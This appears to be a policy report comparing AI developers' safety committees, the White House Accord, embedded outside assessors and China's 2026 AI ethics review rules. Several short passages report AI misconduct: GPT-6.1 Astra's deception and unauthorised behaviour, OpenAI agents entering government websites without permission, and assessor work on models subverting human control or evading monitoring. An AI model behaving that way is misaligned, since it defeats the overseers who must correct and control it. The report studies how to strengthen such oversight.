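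The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 under agreements that strengthened the committee. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even for a model that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only its mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two officials obtained. Directors would otherwise have to weigh the cost to shareholders of a long delay to a release, so the rule makes it easier for them to support one.

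The committee still has two weaknesses. First, its four members rely on briefings from the managers whose plans they review, and if they all hear the same briefing, their different backgrounds help less. Second, its published power applies to releases, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

The advisory group could partly make up for the first weakness, because its members see the test reports in detail. If the leadership rejects one of its recommendations, the group should send the full text straight to the directors before the release, so that they hear the objection from the people who made it.

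OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also makes the board of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible, for the purposes of EU law, for overseeing the risks of its most capable models. OpenAI can still change the framework, but material changes go to both the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee, and the company must publish its reasons for them within 30 days.

In December 2025, OpenAI also announced plans for a Frontier Risk Council, a purely advisory body in which experienced cyber defenders would work closely with its staff. The council could tell engineers things they don't know, but it could not stop a release.

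### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic leaves ordinary decisions to two people. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires a risk report every three to six months on all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than earlier models. The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the evidence and reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report, the internal criticism and the decision only afterwards.

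The officer is a single official, like those who approved algorithms in four of the organisations that Hadley and colleagues studied. The policy has the chief executive and the officer make the decision together, so the officer could presumably block a release that the chief executive wants. But the policy does not protect the officer from dismissal. It protects staff who report breaches, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer.

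Trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company designed the trust to elect a majority of its board. That gives them great influence over who runs the company but only a slow way to affect a particular release. In 2026 Anthropic gave the trust some more direct powers. Since April, the trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

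The trust and the board gain a veto when Anthropic relies heavily on what the policy calls marginal risk. Suppose a new model could help criminals attack a power grid, but three competitors already sell models that could do the same. Anthropic might argue that its model adds little to the danger. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases.

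It makes sense to restrict the use of this argument strictly, because every developer can make it at once. If any one of four models is enough for the attack, withdrawing one barely reduces the danger, so each company can truthfully call its own contribution small while the danger remains. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's rule is better in one respect, because it requires the consent of people who don't manage the company.

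However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument has played a "major role", so the chief executive and the officer could decide that its role was minor and avoid the vote. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic counts a risk report as "significantly redacted" if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust thinks it is, so the managers can't settle the question alone. The same rule would work for deciding whether the marginal risk argument played a major role.

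The board and the trust would also have no fixed standard to apply. Anthropic promises to delay work in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a model that could automate AI research and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The other is when all its competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. In other cases it says it would strongly consider a pause. A veto is still worth having without a standard, but the outcome would depend on who was serving.

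Outside reviewers currently comment after Anthropic's managers have made their decision. If managers approved a report and sent it to the board on 1 October, reviewers might receive it on 8 October and publish their comments by 7 November, more than five weeks after the approval. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board and the trust see a report. For now, it must hold a full outside review only when the trust asks for one or when a significantly redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research.

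Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI promises to. It releases a redacted risk report and describes, at least in general terms, the kinds of redaction it made. At least 200 employees see the full text, and other staff see a version with few redactions. Outside reviewers can publicly criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

### Google DeepMind's councils

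Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, staff draw up a response plan when a model's test results reach an alert threshold, which suggests that a dangerous ability may be close. One or more corporate bodies then review and approve the plan. The framework gives three examples of these bodies: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

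Google's councils can refuse the plans they must approve, so on paper they have more power than OpenAI's advisory group. But Google's framework does not specify which council must approve which plan, and a team may prefer to ask the one most likely to agree. The councils' known leaders are also senior executives, who answer to the same company as the people they review. Under the 2025 framework, Google aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not contained, but it did not promise to publish the councils' decisions. Google has since revised the framework, so some of these details may have changed.

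### How the companies' frameworks scored

Most developers' rules are vaguer than these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) gave the published safety frameworks of twelve companies percentage scores on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

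They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best competitor on every criterion. Suppose there were only two companies and two equally weighted criteria. If one company scored 75% and 25%, and the other 25% and 75%, both would average 50%, but the peer ceiling would be 75%. For the twelve real companies it was 54%, three times the median. A company could reach that score using only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

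Governance showed the widest gap, with a median of 20% and a peer ceiling of 75%. Board oversight was one of six parts of that dimension, alongside decision-making, advisers who can challenge decisions, audit, risk culture and transparency. A company with a strong board committee could therefore still score poorly on governance.

The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and three companies scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In most frameworks, it was unclear who made the final decision or could veto a project, so an outsider couldn't place the companies' committees on the scale of powers.

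Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may be so wide because other industries already know how to govern risk. Weak governance is harder to excuse than weak tests, because a company could copy a bank's risk committee within months, but there is no reliable test to copy for whether a model conceals its abilities.

The study scored documents, as its authors acknowledge, and a company's practice may be better or worse. A documented committee that never meets could score higher than an active one that the company has never described. The scoring also involved judgement, and the benchmark builds on earlier work by co-author Siméon Campos. Anthropic replaced its policy two months later, so its 34% score does not apply to its current rules.

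### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. This looks like a success for internal review, but it is unclear whether a committee was involved. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers and names neither a committee nor the person who made the decision.

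It is not even clear what OpenAI decided. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI chose not to release the model. A delay would be a hold, but OpenAI did not say publicly at the time what conditions the model would have to meet for release.

OpenAI's rules suggest that the Safety Advisory Group should have received a report on the capabilities of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was a frontier model that the company planned to release. If the model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as its predecessor had, it also needed safeguards in case it acted against its developer's wishes. The framework's examples of evidence for such safeguards include showing that a model follows instructions and shows little sign of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on both, so the group would have had good grounds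 to find the safeguards insufficient. The leadership would then have made the decision, and if it had wanted to go ahead, the directors' committee could have imposed a delay.

None of this proves that either body took part. The safety team may have withdrawn the model before the group saw it, or the leadership may have decided without waiting for advice. In November, OpenAI wrote in general terms that staff may review such safety decisions with the advisory group and that the directors' committee oversees them. It is therefore unclear whether the group reviewed this decision.

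OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. It had recently disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and it announced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra just before a White House meeting about the risks of AI. Under that much pressure, OpenAI might have held the model back even without a committee.

The case therefore shows that OpenAI can stop a release, but not that a committee can make it do so. Testing that would require a disagreement in which managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused. Axon's board faced such a disagreement and lost. OpenAI could make future cases easier to judge, without helping competitors or hackers, by publishing the date each body saw the evidence, what it recommended and who made the final decision.

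### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of control. The broadcaster CNA reported that the White House announced dates for these layers on 3 December, after officials had met the companies again.

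| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
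| Independent board committee | Receive the reports of the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance, according to National Law Review. It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone will publish the results. The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Trump described the approach as self-policing.

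The order of the dates is a weakness, because companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December, but the board committees that will oversee those auditors need not have met by then. At a company without such a committee, managers could choose the auditor and agree the fee and scope before any independent director was involved. The committee should at least be able to change those terms at its first meeting. That meeting could also come too early to be very useful, since the minimum standards need not be in place until 31 January and the auditor may have had only a month to test anything. A second meeting in the spring would probably be more informative, but the White House announced no date for one.

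The accord is just as vague about the committee's powers. The committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find, but the accord does not specify what it must do about a serious one. A company could read this as a right to stop a release or only to ask management for an update. Directors can usually do more than an expert committee because they can dismiss the chief executive, but dismissal is a clumsy response to a failed safety test, and an explicit right to hold a release would be easier to use.

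The members of an independent board committee need not be technical experts. A director generally counts as independent if they have no significant ties to the company's management. A retired banker and a former ambassador could both qualify without being able to tell whether a test would have detected a dangerous ability. Even OpenAI's directors' committee, whose sole task is safety, started with one machine learning researcher among its four members. A committee with no technical experts might accept an auditor's reassuring summary because its members do not know what to ask.

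The fourth layer does not create an expert committee, although it could give one somewhere to report. Directors are well placed to decide how much risk the company should accept, but less able than experts to judge how large the risk is. The board committee could appoint its own technical advisers, pay them from its own budget and meet them without managers present. At OpenAI, it could also ask the Safety Advisory Group directly for its recommendations.

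### Embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's internal systems or staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "employee-like access" was a great idea and promised the same. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces both statements.

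On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

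Six Apollo researchers will spend four months assessing safety at OpenAI and publish two reports. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. They can question intermediate versions of models and inspect training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

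Conversations with staff come under stricter rules. If an engineer tells the Apollo team that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

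Critics say this falls well short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR report carried by WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

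After the November announcement, Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety employees, and all three later said they feared it was retreating from its promise. Korbak may have a grievance, but he also knew from his work what outside investigators need.

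OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they learned informally.

The reply explains why a first attempt might be cautious, but the assessors still don't have the access an employee has. An employee can ask a colleague a question without arranging it first, and follow up freely on the answer. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, similarly concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, though he welcomes its choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced it to run the programme. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its weaker commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September.

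Apollo's assessors can speak more freely than employees, because they can publish criticism of OpenAI. They also have more freedom than the members of Axon's board, who could not discuss a product before Axon announced it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out evidence because it is confidential, but not because a finding is unwelcome. Apollo can then explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

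The assessors have no power to stop work. If Apollo found in its second month that training was teaching a model to evade monitoring, nothing in the published terms would require OpenAI to pause the run. The Safety and Security Committee can hold a release, but it gets its evidence from management. OpenAI should therefore let the assessors take urgent findings straight to that committee, without redactions. This would probably improve safety more than access to Slack, and it would need no new institution.

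### A planned industry standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also create a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would launch in late 2026 or early 2027, according to ETV Bharat, citing a September report by the technology publication The Information. The body would be independent of the government, turn the companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to run it, and were still considering whether it should test models itself.

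An industry-wide body founded by AI companies could give their internal committees a common standard, so that "sufficient safeguards" would mean roughly the same at each company. But the body would be judging its own founders, who might prefer benchmarks they already meet. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body with US government backing, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

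Cooperation between competitors also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. A body that only published safety tests would probably be easier to defend than one that told its members when they could release a model.

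## China's ethics review rules of 2026

A Chinese company whose AI project may raise ethical risks needs an expert committee's approval before work begins, and the committee can later suspend or end the project. American AI companies, by contrast, can choose whether to have such a committee and what powers to give it. The Chinese rules are the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), which ten government departments and official science bodies adopted on 20 March 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology leads the scheme and published the official Chinese text, 工信部's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026). The rules took effect immediately, but the ministry did not announce them until 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

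The 2026 Measures build on general rules that have applied to all sciences, including research on people and animals, since 1 December 2023. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) provides an English translation of those rules. Many figures that people attribute to the 2026 Measures come from the 2023 rules or appear in both.

| Rule | Figure | Where it comes from |
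|---|---|---|
| Committee size | At least 7 members | 2023 |
| Attendance at a full review | At least 5 members | Both |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of members present | 2023 |
| Time to decide | 30 days from acceptance, extendable | Both |
| Appeal | Within 3 working days; any new decision within 7 more | 2026 |
| Outside expert panel | At least 5 experts; two-thirds of all of them must agree | 2023 |
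| Panel's answer | Within 30 days | Both |
| Follow-up reviews | Usually every 12 months, or every 6 for high-risk projects | Both |
| Emergency review | Usually within 72 hours | Both |
| Registration | Within 30 days | 2023 |
| Annual report | Before 31 March | 2023 |

### Who needs a review

The 2026 Measures refer back to the 2023 ones, which require an organisation to set up an ethics committee only if its AI research touches ethically sensitive areas. A company without a committee must send its projects to an outside service centre for review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full English translation, somewhat overstates the duty by saying that every company developing AI must set up a committee.

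Unlike algorithm filing, the scheme covers research and development whether or not the company plans to release anything. A research model like the one behind the Hugging Face breach could therefore need an ethics review in China before the project started.

Whether a project is reviewed depends on its leader. Review is compulsory if the work may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The leader assesses those risks using a method drawn up by the organisation's committee. The Measures set no threshold for computing power, or any other numerical threshold that an inspector could check, so a leader who sincerely believes a model is harmless may never apply. Local rules can be broader. Chongqing's guidelines, 重庆市科学技术局's *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), list the supply and use of AI as well as its development among the activities that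 need review.

### A driverless truck project

Suppose a private company wants to develop software that drives trucks around a quarry with no person in control. People work near the trucks, so the project counts as high-risk and needs approval from outside experts as well as the company's committee.

The project leader submits a plan that explains the algorithm, data, tests, funding source and intended users. The leader also submits a risk assessment, which includes plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow research ethics. The committee accepts the application on 1 September.

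The committee's members include experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law, and some come from other organisations. The committee can invite non-voting advisers with no direct interest in the project. Under the Measures, members are to concentrate on human well-being, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. For the trucks, they would ask whether the software can cope with fog or a broken sensor, whether a person can take over, and whether the logs would show what caused a crash. They would also ask whether the benefits justify the risk to the quarry workers.

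If five members attend, a decision needs four votes, so a three-to-two vote produces no decision. The project can't start without approval, so a divided committee delays it.

Unless it extends the deadline, the committee has until 1 October to approve the project, refuse it, or send it back for changes and a second review. Geopolitechs translates the third option as "approval after modification", which is misleading because in the Chinese text the changed project still has to pass the second review. The committee must give reasons for a refusal. The project leader can appeal, but only to the same committee.

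In this case the committee approves the project, and on 5 October the company asks the provincial authority for an expert re-examination, a second review by outside experts. A state-owned enterprise under the central government would ask a ministry instead. The authority appoints a panel that excludes members of the company's committee. The experts check whether the committee followed the rules and judged the risks reasonably, and reply by 4 November. The 2023 measures also require them to consider the state of China's technological development, which could lead them to accept more risk in fields where China wants to catch up.

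The company's committee then makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion. The experts effectively have a veto, because the 2023 measures make it a violation to carry out a high-risk project that has not passed re-examination, although the words "based on" seem to leave the committee some choice. The experts can veto only projects that the committee has approved, since they never see the ones it refused.

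If the committee gives its final approval on 6 November, the company has until 6 December to enter the project in a national register run by the science ministry. The entry includes the plan and the results of both reviews. The company must also have registered the committee within 30 days of setting it up. Before 31 March, the company sends the ministry an annual report on the committee's work and the project's progress. The first follow-up review is due by 6 May, so the ministry may receive the first report before the committee has reviewed the project again.

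At the follow-up, the committee checks whether the company has followed its plan and controlled the risks. If it hasn't, the committee can suspend or end the project. Between reviews, the project leader must also report changes in risk. A decision to run the trucks on public roads, for example, would probably require a new review and another re-examination.

Reviews every six months may be frequent enough for quarry trucks. The usual 12-month interval for other projects is long for a fast-improving model. If its abilities doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold between reviews.

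### Simplified and emergency reviews

Under the simplified procedure, the committee's chair picks two or more members to review a project without a full meeting if its risks are no greater than those of daily life. These members can also review small changes to an approved plan that don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit.

These members can approve a project but can't refuse it. If they object, have doubts or disagree, the case goes to a full meeting. This is a sensible way to save time, because the full meeting can correct a mistaken objection. But a mistaken approval gets no second review, and a chair who wanted a project to pass could choose two members who were likely to agree.

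The simplified procedure also covers follow-up reviews of projects without major adjustments. The Measures make no exception for high-risk projects, so two members could carry out the six-monthly review of the quarry trucks. It would be safer to require a full meeting for at least the first follow-up, when the committee can compare the company's predictions with what happened.

The emergency procedure is for crises such as an epidemic, when a hospital might need a new diagnostic tool within days. The whole review should usually take no more than 72 hours. For a high-risk project, the 2026 Measures give the committee 36 of those hours, leaving about the same for the outside experts. The 2023 measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid a review or lower its standards. Even so, a panel with 36 hours will have to rely heavily on what the developer tells it. A prompt follow-up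 review would partly make up for this, but the 2026 Measures only call for stronger follow-up and set no date.

### Which projects need outside experts

An annex to the Measures lists three kinds of development project that need re-examination:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
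- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

All three come from a list of seven in the 2023 measures. The other four cover work such as altering human embryos. 周, 孙 and 周 (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, write that the 2023 measures introduced both the list and the expert re-examination.

The boundaries of the categories are unclear. For instance, the Measures don't define "human–machine integration". A brain implant presumably qualifies, but an AI companion app for lonely people may not, though it could affect their emotions just as strongly. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists emotional dependence among the risks behind the government's interest in ethics review, so officials may well interpret the category broadly.

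The list also omits the dangers that the leading American developers' thresholds cover, such as help with cyberattacks. A model trained to find security flaws might fit none of the three categories, and the company's own committee could then approve it alone. The ministries can change the list at any time, and they should add these dangers first.

A project on the list can skip re-examination if it is already subject to another regulator's registration, filing or approval process and that process includes ethical requirements. This applies in fields such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The organisation's own committee still has to review the project. *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an explanation by the science and technology department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部科技司), presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden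 on companies.

The filing exemption may remove one of the scheme's main advantages, early review. Experts re-examine a project before development, whereas a company files its algorithm before launch. If a chatbot project skips re-examination because the company will file the chatbot later, the first outsiders to examine it will see a nearly finished product. The Measures don't specify whether a planned filing is enough for the exemption. They should require a completed filing or an outside review of the plan.

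The Measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs states that companies must do so. Such a requirement would closely link ethics review with algorithm filing.

### Service centres

Provincial authorities and ministries can set up service centres hosted by existing organisations. These centres are meant to review projects for organisations without a competent committee and for researchers who have no employer. Each centre must have full-time staff and accept official supervision.

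An authority can also delegate an expert re-examination to a service centre. The Measures forbid a centre to review and re-examine the same project, so that it can't judge its own approval. However, they don't forbid a centre to advise a company on a project and then review it. The ban should cover advice too, because a centre that had helped to write a risk assessment would find it awkward to reject that assessment.

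Organisations that work together on a project can also accept each other's reviews. This avoids duplicate work, but the partners may be tempted to use the most lenient committee. 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, quotes a warning from Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, that recognising another committee's review does not mean skipping review. Liu also says that institutions' ethics committees vary in ability, and that a committee without the right specialists should at least hire independent advisers. He was talking about medicine, where ethics committees have had much longer to gain experience than in AI.

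### What changed after the draft

The ministry published a draft for comment in August 2025. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a translation of that draft, but readers can easily mistake it for the final rules.

| Subject | August 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a committee | Organisations with "the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas |
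| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-examining the same project | Ban |
| Risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected uses, with plans for monitoring and early warning |
| Review criteria | Five headings, none of them on privacy | Six headings, including privacy |
| Laws named for penalties | One | Four |

Most of the changes make the rules stricter. Under the draft, a company could have argued that it lacked the means to set up a committee. Under the final rules, whether it must have one depends on the kind of research it does.

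Unlike the draft, the Measures don't explicitly require the risk assessment to cover misuse. A team that builds a voice-cloning tool for film studios, for example, no longer has to assess explicitly how fraudsters might use it. A committee can still ask, because the Measures also require plans for potential ethical risks in general. But the draft was better on this point, because applicants are more likely to think about a question if they have to answer it in writing.

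### A veto in the hands of the company's appointees

On paper, a Chinese company's ethics committee is more powerful than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Managers who went ahead without the committee's approval or obstructed its work would break the rules.

The organisation sets up the committee itself, and no outsider has to approve its choice of members. The 2023 measures require some members from other organisations but don't say how many, so a committee of seven with only one outsider may comply, even though the other six could outvote that person every time. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years. Neither set of rules prevents the organisation from replacing a member who has voted against a project it favours. The organisation must provide staff, an office and money, and take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently,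 but the Measures don't explain what those are.

Members must keep technical secrets, and neither set of rules requires anyone to publish individual decisions. Members can face penalties for neglecting their duties or helping a company falsify documents. These penalties give them a personal reason to take the work seriously that members of most Western committees lack.

Expert re-examination partly offsets the company's control over its committee, because an authority appoints the expert panel. For projects not on the list for re-examination, the company's appointees make the final decision unless the authorities investigate. Requiring at least a third of every committee to come from outside the company, with fixed terms and removal only for misconduct, would help more than lengthening the list.

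The industry ministry helps decide which projects need a second review, but it also wants ethics review to support the growth of Chinese AI, as the title of its explanation shows. It may therefore hesitate to add a category that would slow down an important industry.

### Penalties through other laws

The Measures set no fines and leave penalties to China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 measures also leave penalties to other laws, but they list the violations, which include starting without approval, going beyond what a committee approved and obtaining approval by fraud.

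Organisations are also the first to investigate violations by their own staff. A higher authority takes over if the organisation or its leaders are suspected. Anyone can report a violation. This may be the most useful check, because an engineer on the quarry project would know whether the company had started work early.

Courts could give companies another reason to comply. China's highest court issued guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026 (reproduced in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*). Judges deciding whether an AI developer was at fault are to consider what it did to prevent harm. They can also draw conclusions against a party that withholds important electronic evidence without good reason. The guidance doesn't mention ethics committees, but a company that skipped a required review would probably find it harder to show it had been careful.

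### Public order and public opinion

The Measures address political concerns, although none of the six review criteria mentions politics. Their scope includes risks to public order, and systems that can influence public opinion are on the list of those that experts chosen by officials must review. Everyone who carries out AI research must also comply with China's constitution and laws.

CSET says the draft requires organisations to confirm that their technology doesn't "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The draft itself refers only to "public order", but CSET's interpretation is plausible because the party controls the authorities that decide what public order means.

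Any country has good reason to examine AI systems that could sway millions of people, but Chinese officials may see a model that helps people organise a protest as more dangerous than one that spreads official propaganda. Company committees know which mistakes are likely to anger the authorities and may give those more attention than, say, discrimination against job applicants. Another country could adopt the review procedure without the category for systems that sway the public, or limit that category to systems that deceive people.

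### The pilot programme

On 9 May 2026, the ministry announced a trial of the scheme in provinces that already had national zones for AI innovation. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* reports that the trial was to run from 1 June to 30 November in one or two cities in each province. The cities would help organisations set up committees and service centres, build a database of risk cases and turn successful methods into more than five technical standards. Each province would carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects and use the experience to update the list.

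The ministry planned to check progress every month and to collect a report from each city at the end. Cities that did well would receive publicity, favourable policies and funding. These rewards could encourage cities to report how many committees they had set up, which is easy to count, instead of how many projects those committees had improved.

Companies were setting up committees at about the same time. The social app Soul announced one for AI ethics and governance in June, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026), though the new rules may not have prompted it. In November, scholars founded a national society for science and technology ethics in Shanghai to work on standards and training, according to WAM's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026). The society could help with the shortage of qualified committee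 members.

Much less information is available about what the reviews have achieved. On 26 August, vice minister Xin Guobin said that multiple cities were being organised to carry out ethics reviews, but he gave no results, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). There appear to be no public figures on how many projects committees have refused, sent back or suspended, or how often outside experts have overruled a committee. Without such figures, nobody outside the government can tell whether the scheme changes projects or mostly produces documents.

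Even full reports from the pilot might not settle this. If experts refused one high-risk project in five on average, a province with only three reviews would still have a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no refusals. The changes that committees demanded would be more informative, because a committee can improve many projects without refusing any.

The national register currently leaves out refused projects, because organisations enter a high-risk project only after it has been approved. Annual reports might mention refusals, but the rules don't require them to. The science ministry could add a few compulsory figures to the form, such as the numbers of applications, refusals and suspensions, and publish national totals without revealing any company's secrets.

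## How a committee's advice reaches a regulator or agency

Chinese companies report to the science ministry every year on what their ethics committees have done. In most other countries a company's committee reports only to the company, even if the company signed the White House Accord. Advice that does reach a public authority gets there by one of six routes.

| Route | Who must act, and by when | If the authority ignores the advice |
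|---|---|---|
| Compulsory referral | The authority must obtain the committee's report before it decides | Its decision stands, but the report may be public |
| Advisory vote | The committee votes on a question from the authority, which decides by its own deadline | Its decision stands, but everyone can see the disagreement |
| Comply or explain | The authority must follow the advice or give written reasons, usually by a fixed date | It can refuse, but refusing in silence breaks the rule |
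| Formal alert | The committee chooses when to warn; the authority has a set time to decide whether to act | It closes the alert |
| Audit report | The company must hire an auditor, usually once a year | The company may still face a penalty if it has broken the law |
| Voluntary disclosure | Nobody has to act, and there is no deadline | Nothing, unless the person who disclosed it goes further |

The first four routes mostly serve committees that a government has set up. A committee inside an AI company usually has only the last two, and neither is reliable, because an auditor decides what to include in the audit report and a voluntary disclosure depends on one person's willingness to make it.

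### Reactor licences: referral by statute

In 1956 a company wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental nuclear reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, consulted a committee of outside experts. They replied that too little was known to be confident that the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission granted the construction permit anyway and did not publish the report. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law. The committee now had to report on every application for a power reactor, and the public had to be able to read its reports. (Fermi 1 partly melted down in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.)

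The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, still works this way. When a company applies for a licence, the NRC's staff check the application and write a safety evaluation. The committee questions the company and the staff, mostly in public, and then sends the commissioners a letter with its conclusions. The letter, except for any classified parts, becomes part of the public record of the application. The commissioners decide, and the committee has no veto. NRC regulations make the agency's advisory committees "advisory only" unless a law provides otherwise.

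The committee advises the commissioners as a group, so the staff whose work it reviews do not control its access to them. Members serve renewable four-year terms. Any commissioner can propose a new member for the others to approve, according to an explanation of the NRC's organisation published by govinfo, a federal archive. The chairman therefore can't choose the members alone, but the commissioners together can decline to renew a critic's term.

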